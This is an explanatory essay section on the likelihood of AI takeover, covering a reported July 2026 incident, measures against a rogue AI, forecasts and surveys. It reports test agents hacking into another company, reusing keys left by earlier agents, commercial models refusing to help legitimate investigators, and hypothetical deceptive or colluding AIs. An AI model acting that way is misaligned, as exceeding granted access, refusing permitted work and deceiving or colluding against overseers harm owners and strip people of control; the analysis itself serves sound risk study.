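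Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that the main reason cyberattacks have not had strategic effects is a shortage of human experts, which AI will ease. Defenders face the same shortage, so they gain too, but organisations with small budgets will probably gain last.

In July 2026 the attacking agents were faster than the defenders at first, going from running code on one machine to controlling large parts of several Hugging Face systems in less than 13 hours. The company tried to investigate with leading commercial models, but they refused to help because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model, on its own computers. Its AI agents then analyzed a record of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions and reconstructed the attack in hours, a job that would usually have taken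 days.

Delangue told Fortune that open models are the fastest way to give every defender what attackers already have. His company's business depends on open models, and attackers can download them too. But defenders do seem to need a capable model, open or closed, ready before an attack.

SANS, which trains security professionals, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't distinguish harmless test code that the agents had scattered around from real malicious software. Willison (2026) quotes the company's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Hugging Face, which has many AI engineers, understood the attack quickly but didn't prevent it, and a local water company would probably have done worse at both. Defenders may still gain the advantage over time, since every flaw that AI finds and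 people fix is one that attackers can no longer use, but the danger is greatest before most of that work is done.

### The last resorts

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three measures against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world and threatens the survival of the state. The United States might conceivably take these measures quickly, alone and with worldwide effect.

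The most violent is to explode nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden voltages in wires on the ground. At its strongest the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, or 500 volts across one centimetre of wire, which can destroy small components. But a metal building without windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and nobody can find out how well real data centres would withstand it without trying. One explosion covers only about 100,000 square kilometres at close to full strength. Covering a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land would therefore take:

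(150 million × 0.1) ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

Nuclear explosions set off to stop an AI would also wreck power grids, and people would need electricity to deal with whatever survived of the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the first explosion for the start of a war and fire back.

Shutting down the internet would leave the AI's copies running but could stop them from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

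- The largest network operators could all stop announcing the routes by which data travels. Washington would have to control nearly all of them at once, and most are probably foreign.
- The organisations that run the 13 root servers, which sit at the top of the system for turning website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 are American, so this is more practical. But other computers keep copies of the records that would last about a day, and an AI could simply use the numbers.
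- Workers could disconnect the internet's main exchange points and undersea cables. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private cables would keep some of it moving.

Any of these would disrupt payments, public safety and the control of vital infrastructure. People would then have to find the remaining copies of the AI without using the internet to coordinate the search.

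The third measure is to use specialised AI against the rogue AI. What Vermeer calls digital vermin would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue needs. A hunter/killer AI would find the rogue's copies and delete them. It could run on whole data centres, while the rogue would have to use whatever computers it could get. But an AI with enough freedom to beat the rogue might be too hard for people to control, and a built-in off switch would give the rogue something to attack. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other measures, though nobody has built them.

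He concludes that none of the three is reliable and that prevention matters most. However, his paper covers an extreme case in which the AI no longer needs human maintainers, and it leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres. Against an AI that still depends on power-station crews, people would have cheaper and safer options. Several need advance agreement between countries, which is why RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) urges developers and governments to coordinate across borders and prepare ways to contain an AI quickly.

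### Would rival AIs keep one another in check?

A hunter/killer AI would be a weapon built for one crisis. Some people hope that many AIs of similar strength could provide more permanent protection by preventing any one of them from taking over. An AI that seized power would threaten the aims of other AIs as well as those of humans, so the others would have reason to resist it or report it. Similarly, states have often joined forces against a state that was about to dominate the rest.

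Rival AIs can stop an attempt only if they stay close in ability to the AI making it. If one company's AI gains several years' progress in a few months, the others may not be able to stop it. Even a balance among AIs might not protect people. In the 1880s the European powers kept one another in check while dividing most of Africa among themselves.

Karnofsky answered the hope for a balance by arguing that AIs on every side might cooperate against humans. They would first have to find one another, and an AI that proposed a conspiracy would risk the other reporting it to win its owner's trust. But AIs may be better than people at making lasting deals, for example by building a joint successor, as the two AIs do in *AI 2027*.

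The July incident gives some evidence that different models can work together. OpenAI found that agents running on two of its models used the same message board, and that one model's agents used a password or key they found there. Agents running on a third model later found keys and code the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of a system. But all three models came from one company, and the agents were taking similar tests, so we can't tell from this incident whether models from competing companies would cooperate against their owners.

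Rival AIs could also fail together without any conspiracy. Most developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and use similar methods, so the models may share blind spots. Suppose that n AIs are watching for an attack. There is a chance c that a flaw they all share makes every one of them miss it, and otherwise each misses it independently with probability q. Then:

chance that all of them fail = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

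If five AIs each have a 10% chance of failing and share no flaw, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 5% chance of a shared flaw that makes them all fail, the total rises to just over 5%, and using 50 AIs instead of five makes almost no difference. A government that bought its defences from several companies would gain much less than it expected unless the companies had trained their models differently.

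AIs with the same flaw don't necessarily share a goal, though. Two AIs that each want a high score, for instance, might betray each other to get one. Similar training is therefore more reason to worry that the defending AIs would overlook an attack than that they would join it.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think a takeover is unlikely to get far enough for any of this to matter. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Before a company lets an AI make important decisions, the AI has to do well at less important ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will switch it off and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

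They also argue that safety can be good for business. The cautious Waymo did best among companies developing driverless cars, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its driverless division. Where the market doesn't reward safety, they want regulators to step in, as happened with steamboats, mines and aircraft.

They recommend resilience to deal with whatever still goes wrong. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes resilience as the ability to react quickly to unforeseen effects, instead of relying on predictions or trying to prevent all harm. It includes better computer security and protection for vital infrastructure, which would help against both criminals and a misaligned AI. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, says of the world's readiness for catastrophe that "we have work to do but we're on track".

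Trusting an AI gradually protects well against an incompetent system but less well against a deceptive one, which would do its tasks lawfully for years to earn trust. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect. They may be right, but then safety comes from solving that problem, and slow adoption only provides more time to solve it.

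The events of July 2026 are harder to fit into Narayanan and Kapoor's account. OpenAI's agents took access to Hugging Face's computers without anyone having decided to trust them with it, during the kind of test that is supposed to come before trust. AI companies also adopt their own models much faster than hospitals or banks do, so an AI that gained control inside one of them could make a lot of progress before the rest of the economy had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly leave out military AI, which is important in many takeover scenarios.

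Other critics object to the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the normal-technology view is probably closer to right than wrong about whether jobs will be unrecognisable by 2035, but expects AI to change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. That could be true without any risk of takeover, so it doesn't affect the normal-technology argument about safety.

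Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might turn out to be zero once we know more. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the question. The comparison supports research and patience, but it also supports continued monitoring, because astronomers kept watching the asteroid until they were sure.

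### Would early failures serve as warnings?

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI systems will cause small accidents before large ones, and people will learn from the small ones. Safety researchers call an early failure of this kind a warning shot. The internet had one in November 1988, when the Morris worm infected thousands of computers, about a tenth of those then online. Within days the US government funded the first centre to coordinate responses to such attacks. The centre was useful, but much worse worms still followed.

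People have drawn conflicting lessons from the July 2026 incident. Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, thinks it exposed a huge blind spot in AI policy. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, thinks self-serving hype pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes. Others weren't surprised, since OpenAI had given persistent agents a hacking test. That may be a fair explanation, but it isn't reassuring, because companies will keep giving difficult tasks to persistent agents, which will be more capable.

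Governments may also struggle to decide when a series of failures has become an emergency. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes an exercise in which criminals exploited a fictional model called FlowGPT, and the players had trouble deciding when the attacks became a national crisis. In the scenario, the state had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting its own mistake. Real governments that have staked money and prestige on a national AI company would also be tempted to wait.

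Warnings are most likely while AIs are capable enough to attempt something dangerous but not yet good at judging whether they will succeed. That period could last for years and include many failures if abilities climb gradually, but it could be very short if they jump. If the warnings later stopped, that wouldn't prove that developers had fixed the problem.

A failure can also serve as a warning only if people hear about it. The public learned of the July attack because the agents broke into another company, which announced it. If they had stayed inside OpenAI's network, outsiders might have learned much less.

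## How likely a takeover is

Some researchers think the likelihood of a takeover hardly depends on which pathway an AI would take or how people would try to stop it. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, compares the situation to chess, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in defending their story about Sable. You can be sure of losing to the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen without knowing which moves he will play. If the same holds for a superintelligence, a takeover is about as likely as the arrival of a superintelligence that wants control, because practical obstacles would do little to stop it.

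### Does intelligence bring power?

We can be confident about Carlsen because he has played thousands of games. Chess ratings turn past results into a forecast:

stronger player's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the stronger player's lead in rating points. With a lead of 1,000 points, the stronger player's expected score is 99.7%, so the weaker player would average about one point in every 300 games. There is no record of games between AI and humanity, so the chess argument has to assume that the AI's lead is large enough.

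AISafety.info accepts that the argument works only where there are many complex strategies to search through. Noughts and crosses is so simple that a careful child can always draw with a genius. The world is complex enough, but it differs from chess in other ways. Chess players see the whole board, whereas an AI planning a takeover would have to guess at secrets and wait for experiments. It also couldn't practise on real governments the way it can learn a board game by playing against itself. Chess players also start with equal forces. Even Carlsen could lose to a good club player if he began without his queen, and an AI that has just escaped is much further behind than that.

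Brilliant people also rarely become rulers. Garry Kasparov was the world's top-rated chess player for about 20 years, but in 2007 he had to abandon a campaign for the Russian presidency. AISafety.info would reply that it counts any trait that helps someone make effective decisions as intelligence, including political skill. That answers the objection but makes the link between intelligence and power true almost by definition. It also leaves open whether an AI that is superb at mathematics would have political skill.

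A superintelligence could run as a million copies, which would resemble a government more than a lone genius. But Joseph Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that such an AI would still face human organisations with the best available technology, including AI systems on their side.

AISafety.info also argues that humans have power over chimpanzees because humans are smarter. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. A single human without education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so human power depends on accumulated culture as well as intelligence. People can also influence the AI they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

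Power comes from resources, position and luck as well as intelligence. A king can inherit an army without being clever. Luck matters less to an AI that can try many times, but much more to one that people will shut down after its first failure. Position matters most in the pathways where people hand it to the AI, since an AI that already runs a company's research or an army's planning doesn't start at a severe disadvantage.

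The chess argument is a good answer to anyone who feels safe because they can't think of a winning plan for the AI. It is strongest for an AI far beyond human ability and much weaker for one only somewhat better than people. It is no evidence about which kind will come first or what goals that AI will have.

### Chains and alternatives

If a takeover requires six steps in sequence, each with an 80% chance of following the last, the chances multiply to about 26%. Having more than one possible pathway to takeover raises the overall chance, so four independent pathways at 5% each give about an 18.5% chance that at least one succeeds.

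But if all four pathways depend on the same condition, which has a 5% chance of being met, and each is certain to succeed if that condition is met, the total probability of a takeover is only 5%.

Real pathways probably fall in between. Suppose the shared condition has a 25% chance of being met, and each of the four pathways then has an independent 20% chance of success. Each pathway still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.25 × (1 − 0.8⁴), or about 15%.

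The six pathways share several conditions:

| Pathway | Aims that conflict with people's | Chips the developer doesn't control | Human help or trust | People fail to correct it in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape to the internet | Needed | Needed | Useful | Needed |
| Survival and copying online | Needed | Needed | Useful | Needed |
| Persuasive agents that spread | Usually needed | Useful | Needed | Needed |
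| Alliances with human factions | Needed | Usually needed | Needed | Needed |
| Control gained inside an AI company | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Gradual handover | A slight conflict may be enough | Not needed | Needed | Needed |

The total probability of a takeover can't be higher than the probability of any condition that every pathway needs. If developers could reliably give AI systems the aims they intended, most of these pathways would be ruled out at once, and a gradual handover would be more likely to leave the owners in charge. The condition in the last column isn't quite the same for every pathway, because people might respond well to a computer worm but badly to an adviser they trust. The first two pathways need almost the same conditions, so counting them separately adds little to the total.

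### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's estimate is the best-known chain of probabilities. He asks whether AI systems that seek power will cause an existential catastrophe (a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's potential) by 2070. The table compares his 2021 figures with those given in 2023 by a group of superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

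| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans strategically and outdoes the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| A version that won't seek power improperly is much harder to build than one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% |
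| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

A takeover requires only the first five premises, which gives a probability of 5.4% on Carlsmith's figures. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The first premise looks much more likely to be true now that AI agents have outdone experienced researchers on some problems and hacked into a real company. If we treat the first two premises as certain and keep his other figures, the probability of a takeover is about 10%.

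Small changes to the inputs change the product a lot. Raising every figure by 15 percentage points (the last is capped at 100%) gives 18%, while lowering them all by 15 points gives 0.8%.

The superforecasters gave higher figures than Carlsmith for the first three premises and much lower ones for the rest. They thought dangerous AI was more likely than he did, but that people would almost certainly contain it. Their overall estimate was 1%, although their six figures multiply to only 0.2%. A group's typical answers don't have to multiply to its typical overall estimate, but a fivefold difference is a reason to be careful with any single estimate made by multiplying probabilities.

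Several critics think Carlsmith's method understates the risk because people are reluctant to give any one premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the result. People may also fail to fully assume the earlier premises when they estimate the later ones. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares gave three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and even the resulting 77% seemed a bit low to him. Carlsmith agrees that these biases are possible, and that his estimate is a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

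Eli Lifland argues in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that people should ask how to reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how to avoid one, as Carlsmith's chain does. If reaching safety takes four successes with an 80% chance each, the chance of safety is 41%, and danger remains in the other 59% of cases. Multiplying the probabilities therefore makes the risk large, whereas it made the risk small in Carlsmith's chain.

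This shows that an estimate made by multiplying probabilities is only as good as the choice of steps, but it doesn't make 59% a better estimate than 5%. In Lifland's version, the danger continues unless people do something special to end it, while in Carlsmith's, people are safe unless several things go wrong. Which assumption is better depends on how hard it is to build AI with the right aims, which nobody knows.

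### Many routes or vivid stories?

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's chain with Soares's view that any of several conditions could cause a catastrophe. In a 2018 book chapter, the researcher Kaj Sotala had argued in detail for considering alternative routes to catastrophe. He asked how an AI might become capable enough, how it might get free of its overseers, when it might turn against people and how many AIs might be involved. He described several answers to each question, so refuting one combination of answers would not rule out the others. An AI might get free by breaking out, for example, or its owners might give it freedom because it earned them more money that way.

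If Sotala is right, a mistake about one pathway changes the total risk fairly little. If four independent pathways each had a 5% chance of leading to takeover, ruling one out would lower the total only from 18.5% to 14.3%. Three answers to each of his four questions would produce 81 scenarios, but that number can mislead, because most of them would still need an AI with the wrong aims and people who fail to correct it. His argument is therefore strong against objections to a single scenario but weak against doubts about a condition that most scenarios share.

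The usual objection is that vivid stories inflate estimates. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was, and another group how likely such a break was together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave a higher probability, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

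Adding up pathways makes this mistake bigger. If six independent pathways really have a 1% chance each, the total is about 6%. If good storytelling raises each estimate to 5%, the total is 26%. Carlsmith has a related doubt about his own argument. It feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks visions of this type are generally wrong. He also notes that the people he talks to most tend to be worried about AI already.

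Forecasters can also underestimate the risk, because they give no weight to pathways that nobody has thought of. So the objection is a good reason to distrust a total built from detailed stories, but we can't infer from it whether the true figure is lower.

### What the surveys asked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 respondents one version of a question about the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the version of the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance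 to outcomes as bad as extinction.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the newest panel forecast. It reports the ninth wave of a survey that began in June 2025 with 339 experts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked experts how likely AI was to directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate for a world in which AI is just a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

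| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| About 30 AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 10% |
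| 59 people at a summit on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

The figures depend heavily on who answers. Most of the people at the summit worked on these risks. An audience at Harvard, asked a slightly altered version of the 2023 question, gave an even higher median, in the range of 40% to 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference to the audience having chosen to attend an event about the subject.

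The wording of the question matters just as much. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But "catastrophic" could mean a loss of $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. That is a forecast of serious accidents and attacks, so it is of very little use for judging how likely a takeover is.

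*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the 2023 question. Because these models were trained on human writing, including these surveys, their agreement isn't independent evidence.

None of these groups estimated the chance of an AI takeover itself. An AI could rule people without killing them, and people could use AI to kill or dominate others without losing control of it. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. If he is right and AI could cause extinction only through a takeover, a 3% chance of extinction would imply a 12% chance of takeover.

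Some individuals forecast takeover directly. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance within ten years at about 35%. Ajeya Cotra's forecast for early 2027 is about hidden agents inside a company, which would be only a first step. These forecasters know the subject well, but they have no record of forecasting anything similar.

### Why the forecasters disagree

The 2022 figures in the table come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. The experts' median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups also disagreed about other dangers. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts the median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. So the gap on AI partly reflects a general difference in how the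 groups treat disasters that have never happened.

Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which works well on most questions. In the tournament, two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other a continuing trend, did better than individual forecasters on the short-term questions. For AI, however, expecting little change worked badly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

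Across all 38 questions with known answers, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and people who forecast the near future better were no more or less worried about the long term. These results therefore don't show that the experts are also right about extinction. The superforecasters' mistakes are a good reason to discount their doubts about how fast AI will improve, but much weaker evidence about whether people could control it.

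In April and May 2023, the institute had 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI debate the risk for eight weeks. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, typically spent 80 hours on the project, and the worried group typically spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

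The two groups started from different views of the world. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what more intelligent species have done to less intelligent ones, and gave many-step arguments more weight. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so they didn't disagree mainly because of misunderstanding.

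They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could operate autonomously in dangerous ways, for instance by avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to reduce their disagreement by only about 5%.

Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability, shows why evidence would do so little. Suppose both groups see something twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Each group's odds of catastrophe should double, which takes the worried group from 20% to 33% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 0.24%. Both have responded correctly, but they are now further apart in percentage points. To bring the sceptics to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one.

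The groups disagreed less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed and whether people will have time to respond.

### Which premises divide people

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) took 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast and used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these by type. They then compared optimists with pessimists on existential risk to look for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two sides settled everything else.

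| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often guests used it |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree on what AI can do now and agree that extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects AI's abilities to grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks good AI systems will block bad ones, as spam filters block spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks a system that keeps modifying itself will eventually fail, and that people won't get a second chance.

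Podcast guests aren't a fair sample of experts, and the reasons they give in public may not be why they hold their views. But the result fits the eight-week argument and the superforecasters' figures for Carlsmith's premises, where the largest difference was over whether people could contain a failure.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion along similar lines. One camp expects superintelligence soon and thinks its owners will control it and dominate everyone else. Another also expects it soon but thinks people will lose control of it. The third expects slower, more limited progress, with AI replacing much human work without overturning the existing order.

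Evidence could in principle settle these disputes, unlike disputes over values. But the most decisive evidence would be an AI strong enough to try a takeover, and such evidence may come too late to be useful.

### Why ability scores don't give a probability

TakeOverBench tries to measure how close AI is to being able to take over. PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, two groups that campaign about the dangers of AI, built the website to track nine abilities:

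- hacking
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- long-term planning
- AI development
- awareness of its own situation
- self-replication

The site combines these abilities into four takeover scenarios and shows how far the best models have progressed towards each. Its makers acknowledge that nobody had tested the newest models on some of the benchmarks, that researchers have studied the scenarios too little, and that nobody knows what score would be dangerous.

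The scores depend heavily on the choice of scale. For long tasks, the site at first counted a model as 100% of the way if it succeeded half the time on work that takes a human expert 8 hours. A commenter from METR objected that METR's own working minimum was 40 hours, and the site adopted that figure in January 2026. That change alone would have lowered the score of a model that could manage 8-hour tasks from 100% to 20%.

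Even perfect scores wouldn't give the probability of a takeover. A model with full marks for eight abilities and zero for self-replication would average 89%, but it would fail in any scenario that required it to copy itself. A model with full marks for all nine might not have the goal of taking over, or might face defenders with equally good AI. The scores can indicate whether a takeover is possible or unlikely for now, but its probability also depends on the AI's goals and on how people respond.
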